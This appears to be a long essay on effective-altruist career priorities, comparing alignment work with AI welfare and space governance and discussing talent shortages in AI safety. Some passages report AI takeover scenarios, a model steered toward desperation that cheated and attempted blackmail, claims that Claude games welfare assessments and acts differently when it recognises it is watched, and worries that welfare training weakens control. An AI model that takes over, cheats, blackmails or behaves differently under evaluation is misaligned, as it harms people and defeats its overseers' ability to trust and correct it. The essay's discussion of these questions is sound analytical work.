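The calculation treats the risks as independent, so that reducing one leaves the other unchanged. The comparison is fair if each percentage point of risk is equally hard to remove. Solving one problem removes 90 points and halving both removes 45 points twice, so the two plans would then take the same effort, but halving both does three times as well. Ord thought halving both would probably be easier, which would be true if the last points of risk were the hardest to remove. But halving both would be impossible if a partial solution to alignment did nothing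 to reduce the risk.

MacAskill agreed with Ord's general point, but he had been thinking of someone with different numbers, such as a 90 percent takeover risk and other problems that would destroy half the future's value. With those numbers, the expected value is 5 percent of the best possible. Eliminating the takeover risk raises it to 50 percent, while halving both problems raises it only to 0.55 × 0.75, or about 41 percent. MacAskill still thought the case for working on both was strong, because halving both is probably easier than eliminating the takeover risk.

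Halving both is indeed a smaller task in this case, because it removes 70 points instead of 90: 45 from takeover risk and 25 from the other loss. If every point is equally hard to remove and people can remove 90, the best split is 65 from takeover risk and 25 from the other loss. That gives 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, which is better than spending everything on takeover, though most of the effort still goes there.

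These plans describe what the whole world might achieve, but one person would reduce either problem by only a tiny fraction of a point. The last two columns below show how much a one-point reduction in each problem raises the future's expected value. For Ord's example, the table treats a wasted future as worth nothing. The last row uses MacAskill's figures for S and F, and its 20 percent covers every existential catastrophe, including takeover.

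| | Catastrophe risk | Other loss | Value now | Catastrophe risk removed | Both halved | Gain per point of catastrophe risk | Gain per point of other loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's example | 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% | 30.25% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MacAskill's reply | 90% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 41.25% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MacAskill's illustration | 20% | 90% | 8% | 10% | 49.5% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With Ord's figures, the next point is worth the same in either field, so a person should choose the field where she can remove more risk. With the figures from MacAskill's reply, a point of takeover risk is worth five times as much, so she should work on takeover unless she could make more than five times as much progress on the other problems. Points in the two fields become equally valuable once takeover risk has fallen to 50 percent. With the figures in the last row, progress on the other problems is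 worth eight times as much. The relative value of the two kinds of work changes by a factor of 40 between the second and third rows, and it depends on numbers that nobody can measure.

An employee of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, gave MacAskill a reason to estimate the other loss as much lower. This person thought it unlikely that humanity would lose between 10 and 90 percent of the future's value. If a world that avoids takeover loses at most a tenth of its value, and the takeover risk is 90 percent, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth at least nine times as much as reducing the other loss by one point. On this view, MacAskill's other problems matter mainly where work on them also makes a takeover less likely.

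Some of the work affects both problems, so progress on one may make the other easier or harder. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, describes MacAskill's proposal to give AI systems income and welfare standards. A misaligned system would then have something to lose, and might accept a deal instead of attempting a takeover. But granting rights to AI systems could also restrict the methods researchers may use to align them.

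### Whether superintelligence will settle the rest

Ord noted that someone who wants to ignore the other problems needs a further assumption, for example that an AI which doesn't take over will solve them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this view and argues against it. On this view, if superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans) is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. Either way, the argument goes, alignment is the only one of these problems that needs work now.

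They accept this for some problems. Someone who looks for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until AI can do it much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

For other problems, though, the help may come too late. A small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a country or an AI company. The group would then control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI systems could seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

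Institutions also change slowly. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so today's choices may determine who controls superintelligence when it arrives. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Their evidence that a new treaty is being discussed comes mostly from private correspondence with senior international civil servants, so the date is uncertain.

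Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows which country will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having them all. Once a country had won, it would no longer have this reason to share. The expected amount is the same in both cases, so the preference assumes that each extra share is worth less to a country than the one before. That is plausible if the country wants wealth, but less so if its government mainly wants to dominate its rivals.

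These answers refute the claim that everything except alignment can wait, but they support work on some problems more than others. They are strongest for the concentration of power, because a group that seized control could prevent anyone from correcting the mistake. They are weaker for AI welfare. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some chances to protect AI systems may pass early, but they also say the most important work now is research into which rights would be desirable, and later AI systems may be able to do much of that research.

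### If AGI arrives within a few years

Some people in AI safety think AGI will arrive before new fields have time to develop. MacAskill agrees that work on the neglected problems does less good if AGI is only about three years away, but says it would still do some. He adds that people should also care about scenarios where AGI comes later or AI improves more slowly after reaching human level.

A common response is to concentrate on short timelines anyway, because one person's work might matter most if AGI arrives soon. MacAskill doubts this. If AGI arrives later, a movement has longer to grow and people know more about what they are doing. If it arrives very soon, events will probably be too chaotic to steer easily. He also expects the future after a rapid transition to be worse on average, even without a catastrophe, which makes avoiding a catastrophe less valuable. He gives no figures for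 these judgements. Someone who thinks AGI is probably two years away could accept all of them and still choose alignment, because there might be no time to do anything else.

MacAskill thinks timing gives university students in particular a reason to work on the neglected problems. He assumes the typical member of a university effective altruism group is 20 and needs at least three years to make a useful contribution to AI safety. A student who joined in 2025 would therefore start in 2028 at the earliest. If AGI arrives when MacAskill thinks most likely, she will have a few years of useful work. If it comes sooner, she will have almost none, even though that is when extra technical researchers are needed most. Many of the neglected problems will still need work after it is too late to change how alignment turns out. They also matter more relative to AI takeover if AGI comes late, because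 MacAskill thinks takeover is less likely then.

He didn't consider this argument decisive in 2025, but expected it to become stronger over the next couple of years. By the same calculation, a student who joined in late 2026 would start in 2029. But a student would also need time to become useful on AI welfare or space governance, perhaps more time, because those fields have so few people to train her. If governments settle the rules for space in 2027, she will be too late to influence them. The argument works best for problems that will last, such as which rights AI systems should have.

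MacAskill thought the best counterargument was that AI safety was growing so fast that student groups should take advantage of it while they could. Because of this, he said his advice would depend on the local group. Where possible, he would have universities keep both kinds of group and hold joint events on the AGI transition.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI risk, objected that at least one of the neglected problems was probably unsolvable without a decades-long pause in AI development. For instance, protecting AI welfare may require understanding consciousness, and AGI may favour concentrated power whatever people do. Dai worried that a new movement would fill up with people whose jobs and status depended on having solutions, and who might therefore be slow to admit that the world needed a pause.

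MacAskill answered that people should consider how much good they can expect to do, even if they can't solve a problem completely. He thought extra time had strongly diminishing returns, so stretching the fastest period of AI progress from six months to a year would do at least as much good as stretching it from one decade to two, and would be far easier.

Dai replied that this may be wrong if a good future requires solving several problems. If time is measured in years, one of his formulas gives a 50 percent chance of solving a single problem with no pause, 75 percent after ten years and 87.5 percent after twenty. The second decade adds half as much as the first. If people must solve four such problems, the chance of solving all four rises from 6 percent to 32 percent and then to 59 percent, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Ord's argument for working on both risks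 depends on the same kind of multiplication. Here the multiplication favours a long pause, which would be a reason to work on making one possible, whether a person would otherwise have chosen alignment or AI welfare.

MacAskill favours slowing AI development once AI systems can do AI research themselves. But in February 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that stopping new training runs now would do harm, because less scrupulous companies would catch up with the leaders. Chips would also keep accumulating, so progress could be faster and more dangerous when the pause ended.

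### Neglected work inside alignment

In the same interview, MacAskill restated his case for effective altruists to work on problems other than alignment and named AI rights and wellbeing as the most obvious choice. He expects these to become mainstream concerns within about five years. If he is right, others will eventually do much of the work, and effective altruists who start now will add value mostly by doing it sooner or by influencing the people who come later.

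He also wrote that some alignment researchers responded to a draft of his 2025 essay by saying that the habits of mind he valued were just as important in their field. Many researchers study the behaviour of today's models, for example by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Fewer think about how to align a superintelligence that might recognise every test and do the equivalent of millions of years of reasoning. Some of the researchers he spoke to said that people who thought about this larger problem added much more value than those who treated AI safety as an ordinary job.

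Wiblin therefore includes "hard-problem alignment thinking" in a list of neglected problems, alongside AI rights, AI character and the concentration of power. So an alignment researcher who is good at such work may be able to move to a neglected problem without leaving alignment, keeping the knowledge and colleagues she would lose by starting again in space governance.

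## Which people is AI safety short of?

MacAskill's case for moving relies on other people filling many of the alignment jobs that effective altruists leave. How well they would fill them depends on the job. AI safety employers reject nearly everyone who applies for some posts and struggle to find anyone suitable for others. Effective altruists have argued since 2015 about which people their causes lack, and for several years they confused one another by treating talent as a single thing.

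### From money to people

At first the movement lacked money. Early staff at 80,000 Hours earned about £15,000 a year, so $100,000 could have paid four of them. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) recall an argument for earning to give that newcomers often heard. If an altruist turns down a job at a charity, someone else will do similar work, but whoever takes a highly paid job in her place will probably keep the money.

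By July 2015, 80,000 Hours (2015) thought that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. MacAskill had asked four of its team, including himself, what share of altruistic graduates from a good university should do so if they were open to any career. The answers ranged from 10 to 20 percent. Organisations in the movement said they lacked people more than money, and some donors could already pay several salaries each. Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, planned to spend most of its money within 40 years and would need skilled people to spend it well. A month later, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn*, Wildeford (2015) put the share closer to 50 percent, and perhaps as high as 80. He argued that a few staff can create opportunities that take a lot of money to fund.

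That November, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defined a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than a donation equal to her salary. AI safety was one of the examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had added the $1 million it thought the remaining good proposals needed. Other funders wanted to pay researchers but couldn't find enough. Raising salaries wouldn't help much, because training took years and few people were interested.

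This definition compares the value of a worker with the value of money, not the worker's value in different fields. So even a large talent gap in AI safety can't show that someone should work there rather than on AI welfare, which may have a talent gap too.

### How the phrase misled applicants

Many people took "talent-constrained" to mean that a talented person would easily find a job. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* is a pseudonymous account of 20 applications in 12 months that led to no offer. Its writer took the rejections to mean "we meant capable people. Not you." Ngo (2019), in *The career and the community*, blamed the phrase for leaving a number of talented graduates disillusioned with the movement and without jobs in it.

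80,000 Hours had already tried to correct the mistake in November 2018, in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. It now held that problems are short of particular kinds of people. Work on AI, for example, lacked machine learning researchers who understood alignment and could open up new lines of research, people who could run a non-profit with fewer than 50 staff, and people with enough policy experience to hold influential government posts. Talent gaps often exist because few people fit such narrow descriptions, so a gap is some evidence that most applicants can't fill it.

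A typical application process accepts between 1 and 10 percent of applicants. An organisation that is three times as keen to hire as usual might accept between 3 and 30 percent, so it will still reject most applicants.

Higher pay doesn't always solve a shortage of staff. Suppose an organisation with ten equally paid staff has to offer 10 percent more to attract an eleventh. If it then raises everyone's pay to be fair, hiring the eleventh costs about twice the old salary in total. An organisation may also have enough money and applicants but nobody with time to manage new staff.

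Ngo thought "skills-constrained" could also mislead people. He was excited about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, largely because its team had excellent networks, good credentials and a detailed knowledge of American politics. Someone who focuses only on acquiring skills may neglect these other assets, which are especially important in government.

By 2020, Todd thought the movement had first needed money, then talented people in general, and now needed specific skills and the capacity to train and manage newcomers. His evidence included a hiring round at Open Philanthropy, where more than 100 applicants had strong CVs and seemed committed to its mission. Open Philanthropy gave 12 of them trials lasting months and hired five, though it could have afforded more. Todd thought it still lacked people who could work as researchers straight away, but he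 admitted that he didn't know why it hadn't hired more.

### The best applicant and the next best

In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Rob Wiblin used a simulation to test whether losing the best applicant matters much when hundreds of people apply for a post. He drew imaginary applicants at random and compared the best with the second best. If ability is normally distributed, as height roughly is, the gap between them shrinks as more people apply and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the best applicant is a modest setback.

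The result changes if ability has a log-normal distribution, as income roughly does, with a few people far above the rest. A larger pool of applicants is more likely to include someone exceptional, so the gap between the top two can widen as more people apply. The people hired for the most competitive posts may then be the hardest to replace.

The second-best applicant can still be very useful when the gap is wide. A log-normal quantity is the number e raised to a normally distributed power. If that power has a standard deviation of 1 and the top two applicants differ by 0.3 in it, the best is e^0.3 = 1.35 times as productive as the second, who would still do about 74 percent as much work. The absolute gap is wider in a larger pool mainly because both applicants are better.

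Wiblin didn't know which distribution fits real jobs. He suspected that ability varies a lot among top academic researchers, but had seen evidence that output is normally distributed even among doctors. Employers also make mistakes, so the person they rank first may not be the best. When he added errors that typically made applicants look between 0.4 and 2.2 times as productive as they were, the gaps shrank.

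The number of posts matters as well. With a log-normal distribution, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. An organisation that hires ten people at once therefore loses little if the tenth declines, but much more if the best of the ten leaves and the eleventh replaces her.

*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) reports a survey of 25 people at a meeting for leaders of effective altruist organisations. Some of them estimated how much money would compensate their organisation for hiring its second choice instead of its first, or for leaving the post empty. The last column below is calculated from their average answers.

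| | Compensation for hiring the second choice | Compensation for an empty post | Value of the second choice, as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior post | $50,737 | $272,222 | 81% |
| Senior post | $455,278 | $1,450,000 | 69% |

By these estimates, someone else would do most of the work in either kind of post, but a senior person is harder to replace. But few people answered, and not all of them worked on AI. They also had a motive to think their hires exceptional, since that belief helps them recruit. In a discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, one participant argued that most jobs in the movement are ordinary business functions, such as marketing and fundraising, which most applicants could do well enough.

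An organisation may also have no second choice to hire, like the charities that hired anyone good enough. Todd thinks a fast-growing organisation may hire this way for years before it reaches its full size. Koehler described the opposite case, in which a field has only a hundred good openings and more than a hundred people who could fill them.

### Thousands of newcomers and few mentors

Most newcomers to technical AI safety enter through fellowships, short research programmes under a mentor. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed roughly three years of published writing on hiring in the field. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical programmes in 2026. According to her unpublished research, many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

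Such rates make the competition look worse than it is, because they are based on applications rather than people. Imagine that 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, which have 30 places each. Every programme accepts 3 percent of its applications, but 300 of the 1,000 people get a place. The UCLA Anderson Review describes an economic model of hiring in which unsuitable applicants rejected by one employer apply to the next, so they appear in many applicant pools. We therefore can't infer from a low acceptance rate how many able people the field is turning away.

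Better evidence comes from John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. He interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations told him they lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore want people who need almost no supervision, and reject promising applicants who need more.

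Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. If 400 people apply for the 12 junior posts, it accepts 3 percent of them. If another 400 equally good people apply, it still hires 12. If it finds a fifth senior researcher, it can hire 15, and if one of the four leaves, it can supervise only nine. So an organisation can reject 97 percent of its applicants and still be badly short of senior researchers.

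Teichman synthesised his impressions and didn't report how many people held each view. MATS Research chose the organisations, and few of the interviews covered governance. He also found that some large organisations had enough senior staff to grow but couldn't get approval for more posts, so a shortage of mentors wasn't what limited their growth.

Part of the apparent shortage may come from how employers judge applicants. Teichman found that employers relied most on having worked with an applicant or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. An able person whom nobody in the field knows may look like a risk. Żurek adds that some fellowships receive thousands of applications and have little time to read each one, and that many accept fewer people than they have room for. If employers are overlooking good people, better selection could help them replace some of the effective altruists who leave.

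### Managers, operations leaders, grantmakers and officials

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) reports the views of Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. He said research managers, who supervise projects and the people doing them, were hard to find. Most people who care about AI safety want to do research themselves. But a good manager needn't be a great researcher, and Kidd thought project managers and executive coaches from outside the field could do the job well. He also wanted more people who had run teams of 30 or more.

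Job advertisements show a similar difference between the work most newcomers train for and the work of running organisations. From March 2023 to March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each labelled with one or more of the main skills it required.

| Skill | All 3,654 postings | 349 leadership postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
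| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52% |

Job advertisements measure demand, but a shortage also depends on supply. Employers ask for research skills most often, and most fellowships teach them. Management skills could be scarcer than research skills, even though far fewer postings ask for them. At the large AI companies, 49 percent of the 645 postings asked for information security, and Żurek found very few programmes that train people for it.

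The postings have other weaknesses. Employers fill many senior jobs privately, one advertisement may cover several posts, and the operations label included strategy until mid-2024. The labels also don't record every skill a job needs, so the 9 percent doesn't mean that leaders can do without technical knowledge.

Operations covers work such as finance, contracts, recruitment and running programmes. Żurek found that organisations could hire accountants and lawyers from outside AI safety, but usually wanted programme managers who already knew the field. Heads of operations were particularly scarce. Employers wanted people with both experience and commitment to the mission, but most candidates they found had only one. Not having a head of operations can stop an organisation from hiring researchers, so it may lose more than one person's work.

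Grantmakers decide which projects a funder should support. Żurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, who has worked as a grantmaker, that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety, although they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell said they were too busy to pursue every promising opportunity. Another grantmaker told Żurek that senior researchers who moved into grantmaking would usually give up a huge amount of other valuable work, and that this loss might outweigh the benefits. Funders therefore often hire young people and train them. Using senior people to fill one shortage makes another worse, and a field such as AI welfare has the same effect when it recruits them.

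Government experience is scarce for different reasons, and more machine learning graduates would do little to fill the posts that need it. Teichman's interviewees met technically strong applicants who didn't know which agencies existed or how officials make policy, and much of this knowledge comes only from working in government. Żurek notes that a job may also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels.

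In 2025, Conor Barnes and Todd surveyed 38 people who ran AI safety organisations. Barnes (2025) reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that these respondents had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. But he reported that one to three years of policy experience was plenty for an AI policy job. Several respondents said the same amount of relevant experience, plus a short course or fellowship, could be enough for posts outside technical research. If so, the field could fill some of these gaps fairly quickly. Barnes didn't say how many respondents named each shortage, so we can't tell from his list how serious each one is.

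BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* likewise found that organizations wanted people who could lead work independently and rarely insisted on years of AI safety experience. BlueDot recommends its own introductory course as the way to start, so it benefits if experienced outsiders believe this. Żurek had been in the field for four months, and she warns that she relied heavily on MATS, Kidd and a few grantmakers, so when several of these sources report a shortage of research managers, they are partly repeating one another.

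### What alignment loses when someone leaves

A junior researcher and a mentor may be equally committed to alignment, but alignment loses much more if the mentor leaves. Suppose the junior does 5 units of work a year with supervision, and the best applicant her employer rejected would do 4. If she leaves, alignment loses 1 unit. The mentor does 10 units herself and supervises three juniors, who do 15 between them and could do nothing useful without her. If nobody replaces her, alignment loses 25 units. If her replacement is 69 percent as good, like the second choice for a senior post in the survey, it loses about 8.

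Suppose also that each of them would do four-fifths as much work in AI welfare as she personally does in alignment. In the earlier invented example, a unit of AI welfare work was worth 10 units of alignment work under logarithmic returns, and about 1.4 if the value of an extra unit was inversely proportional to the square root of the effort. The table gives the gains in units of alignment work that would do the same amount of good.

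| Who moves | Loss to alignment | Gain with logarithmic returns | Gain with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher, replaced | 1 | 40 | 5.7 |
| Mentor, replaced | 8 | 80 | 11 |
| Mentor, not replaced | 25 | 80 | 11 |

The junior should move in either case. The mentor should also move if returns are logarithmic, even if nobody replaces her. With square-root returns, she should move only if somebody from outside alignment can replace her. Her importance to alignment makes her choice depend much more on how steeply returns diminish, but doesn't by itself determine whether she should move.

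The example probably overstates the gain from the junior's move. She would need a mentor in AI welfare, just as she does in alignment. If she could do only half a unit of useful work there without supervision, her gain under square-root returns would be 0.7, which is less than alignment would lose. A new field may therefore have the least use for the people alignment can most easily spare. A mentor who moved could also supervise juniors in AI welfare, which would add to the gain from her move.

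Juniors also become mentors. Żurek reports that 80 percent of the people who took part in MATS before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and Ngo argued that a shortage expected in 15 years is a reason to train people now. But when one junior leaves a crowded programme, another can take her place and gain the same experience. The future loss is then the difference between what the two would later contribute, which is large only if the first was unusually promising.

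### Why employers' wishes are weak evidence

An employer who asks for more research managers is describing what would help their own organisation. The benefit to the world also depends on how good that organisation's work is and what the managers would otherwise do. Employers lose nothing by asking, and they gain from having more applicants to choose from. Ngo noted that every organisation has a reason to encourage as many people as possible to apply, which can give the whole community the impression that such jobs are the best ones.

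An employer that values its existing staff highly doesn't necessarily have reason to hire more people like them, as 80,000 Hours explained in a 2018 correction. Hiring takes money and senior people's time, and the new person may do badly.

Predictions about what the field will need are weaker still. When a reader asked how well MATS Research's earlier account of hiring needs, from 2024, had held up, Teichman replied that they hadn't specifically assessed this. He thought its broad categories were still sound but that demand was shifting between them, partly because of automation. Someone who trains for three years to fill a shortage reported today may find that the shortage has ended.

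None of these surveys compared the same person's value in two fields. It would be more useful to ask an alignment team what it would give up to keep a particular mentor for another year, and an AI welfare group what it would give up to have her. Moss and Sleegers' question about first and second choices comes closest to this, but it compares two people for the same post.

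## How neglected are AI welfare, space governance and similar problems?

AI welfare has few groups that one could ask what they would give up for a particular mentor. People who call a field like this neglected usually point to how few people work in it, and MacAskill's case for moving into such fields relies partly on these counts. But the count depends on who is included, and a low count doesn't always mean that another person would do much good.

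### Five people or five hundred

In *Space governance* (2022), 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 to 500 people worked directly on the subject. It thought that fewer than five of them were researching it from a longtermist perspective, meaning one focused on the very long-term future, and that their combined work might equal one full-time job. In a later forum comment, Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, said that lists of such people usually have 10 to 15 names. He put their combined work at about three full-time jobs and was about 90 percent sure that he knew of everyone.

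Most of the larger group works on issues such as weapons, debris and mining law. The smaller group asks who should own other star systems, or what instructions people may send to automated spacecraft that have already left Earth. Someone who wants to work on these long-term questions is joining a field of three or a field of 450, depending on how much the larger group's work helps to answer them.

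The table compares the value of one more person working on the long-term questions under three assumptions, using the logarithmic and square-root returns from the earlier example. Values are relative to the case where everything the larger group does helps, which is set to 1.

| Share of the other 447 people's work that helps | Equivalent number of workers | Value of one more, logarithmic returns | Value of one more, square-root returns |
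|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 450 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 25 | 18 | 4.2 |
| None | 3 | 150 | 12 |

The last row may be about right for rules on other star systems, but space mining is harder to classify. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that give companies rights over resources in space. These laws could become the precedent for everything further away, so lawyers who work on them may be doing longtermist work even if they have never heard of longtermism.

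If a headcount defines a problem narrowly, the estimate of the problem's importance also has to use that narrow definition. One of 80,000 Hours' more concrete reasons for working on space governance is that attacks on satellites could start a war. A country that lost the satellites it uses to detect missile launches would be less sure whether it was under attack, and might escalate. But several think tanks already work on defence in space, so an estimate of importance that includes the danger of war shouldn't be combined with a headcount of three.

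The long-term questions could still deserve more people. If returns are logarithmic and everyone is equally productive, effort should be proportional to importance. Three workers out of 450 would then be too few if these questions make up more than 1/150 of the field's importance. Stone isn't sure how much they matter. He thinks races to other star systems probably matter little, although MacAskill and Moorhouse take them seriously. He also guesses that a country or company growing very fast with AI could dominate the world before it needed anything from space. But he argues that whoever controls launch sites, asteroids and the Moon's poles when AGI arrives may keep that advantage for a long time.

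### Is space governance a separate problem?

Some effective altruists argue that space governance is a speciality, like international policy, rather than a problem to compare with alignment. Someone who knows space law can help prevent a great-power war, monitor the climate or reduce s-risks. On this view, the number of specialists is a poor measure of neglect until we know how many each of those problems needs. It would also make more sense for specialists to build networks and advise people working on other problems than to compete with them for recruits.

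A sceptic who might help to award grants for commercial space research went further, arguing that low tractability holds back space governance more than neglect does. Everyone involved in space knows that blowing up satellites is a terrible idea, but the superpowers have tested weapons for doing it. Regulators already know about debris, and SpaceX needs low orbits to stay usable because it makes its money there. More policy papers wouldn't make powerful governments agree to rules or obey them.

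80,000 Hours accepts that governments and companies mostly follow their existing interests and will usually be hard to influence. But there has been some progress on weapons. After United Nations working groups discussed how countries should behave in space, several countries promised not to test anti-satellite missiles.

80,000 Hours also suggests that agreement may be easier on very distant questions. No government can be sure that its country will exist in a thousand years, so it gives up little by agreeing to share other star systems, and may agree just to show that it is cooperative. The 1979 Moon Agreement is evidence against this. It set demanding rules for natural resources in space when nobody could yet mine them, and the biggest space powers still refused to join.

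The longtermist part of the field also seems to have shrunk. It was briefly fashionable among effective altruists, partly thanks to money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, many people in it apparently moved to AI safety or s-risks. The low headcount alone doesn't show whether those who knew the field best found it unpromising or had just lost their funding.

### A few dozen people in AI welfare

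In 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote in *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* that it knew of perhaps a few dozen people working on the most important questions about AI welfare, and of little dedicated funding. *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, a May 2025 announcement by a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, also put the number working full time at a few dozen. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that technical AI safety had the equivalent of 600 full-time workers that year.

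These figures can replace some of the invented ones in the earlier example, which gave alignment 50 times as much effort as AI welfare. If 40 people work on AI welfare and 600 on alignment, the ratio is 15. With the example's other numbers unchanged, an effective altruist would do 2.4 times as much good in AI welfare as in alignment under logarithmic returns, instead of eight times. Under square-root returns she would do only about 0.6 times as much, so she should stay in alignment. Because "a few dozen" is vague, the logarithmic estimate could also be 1.6, with 60 people in AI welfare, or 3.8, with 25.

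The field has grown since those counts. Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes two new non-profits and several university workshops. In early 2026, the newsletter reported two more organisations, one of them at the University of Cambridge. MacAskill had said almost nothing existed to train people for the neglected problems, but by then MATS and two other programmes had fellows or mentors working on AI welfare. But Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had published on the subject, closed in 2025.

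Paid jobs in AI welfare are still scarce. Eleos AI, a non-profit that assesses the welfare of AI systems, had three people when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed its director, Robert Long, in November 2025. By mid-2026 it had at least four senior staff and was hiring research scientists and a head of operations, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, which listed no other jobs. The newsletter's early 2026 issue had listed a full-time and a part-time job at New York University and an adviser's job at Longview. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' job board carried about 100 postings a month in AI safety and security over the three years to March 2026. A newsletter will miss some vacancies, but not enough to explain the difference.

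Much of the new money pays for fellowships and projects. In 2025, Longview and two other funders issued what Digital Minds Newsletter calls the first large-scale call for proposals on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. A second round closed in July 2026 and offered researchers $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years. Such a grant suits someone with a doctorate and a research plan much better than someone who needs a manager and a permanent job. Good Ventures also seemed open to funding work on these topics.

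How much money goes to AI welfare research depends on what one counts. The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. If that counts, the field is well funded. The results could help people judge whether an AI system is conscious, but Astera isn't paying anyone to decide how companies should treat their models.

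### What companies have taken on

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has done more on AI welfare than other leading AI companies. It hired a researcher, Kyle Fish, to work on the subject, let Eleos assess some of its models, and has published its own welfare assessments. A count of people in the field would probably leave out some who do relevant work. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, found 171 patterns of activity in a version of Claude that represent emotions and affect its behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model was more likely to cheat at its tasks and to attempt blackmail. This is alignment research, but it may also help people understand what a model's inner states are like.

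Other organisations are doing smaller amounts of work. Two Google DeepMind researchers have written about how a society might treat AI systems while its members disagree about whether those systems are conscious. The Center for AI Safety has published an index of what AI models treat as good or bad for themselves.

A company that starts working on AI welfare may do some of what effective altruists would have done, but it can also give outsiders more to do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Claude has learned to do well on Anthropic's welfare assessments. He cites measurements of internal states in which one Claude model appeared markedly happier once it recognised that the welfare team was asking. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in selling a model that seems content. An independent assessor may therefore be more useful once a company has begun to assess its own models.

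In October 2026, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. CBS News reported in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) that the ban applies only to extreme cases with no discernible purpose, not to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or model testing. Claude may also end extreme conversations itself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). Nobody now needs to work on persuading Anthropic to adopt such a rule, but the company adopted it while unsure whether Claude has interests at all, and few people are working on how to find out.

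Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, thinks Anthropic is making a dangerous mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he asserts that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He mainly objects that Anthropic tells Claude, in the document that guides its training, that the company is unsure whether Claude's interests count morally. He expects a system trained this way to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and doubts that people could control it once it was more capable than they are. Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures while he is in his post, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

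Progress at one company therefore doesn't mean the others will follow, and people who work on AI welfare don't all want the same thing. Lawmakers in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington state have introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI. They are giving the subject attention, but someone who supports AI rights can't count them as colleagues. If Suleyman is right, protecting models does harm, and it's fortunate that so few people work on it. But his argument is a weaker objection to research on whether AI systems can suffer. 80,000 Hours also warns that people could cause a catastrophe by freeing AI systems that have no moral status, so good evidence would be valuable whichever mistake one fears more.

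Such evidence may be hard to get. A system trained on human writing can say that it is conscious whether or not it is, and a clever enough system could pass a behavioural test without having any experiences. Researchers can instead check whether a model has the features that a theory of consciousness requires, but philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about which theory is right. The philosopher David Chalmers recently surveyed the available tests and concluded that none can settle whether an AI is conscious.

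Long thinks researchers can do some useful work without first solving the problem of consciousness. He distinguishes whether a system's welfare matters from what would be good for the system if its welfare did matter. Researchers can already study whether a model's preferences are stable, or whether its reports about itself match what is happening inside it. The results would help a company choose cheap precautions, but they would be less useful to a legislature deciding whether AI systems should have rights, because that depends much more on whether the systems have experiences.

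### Concentration of power

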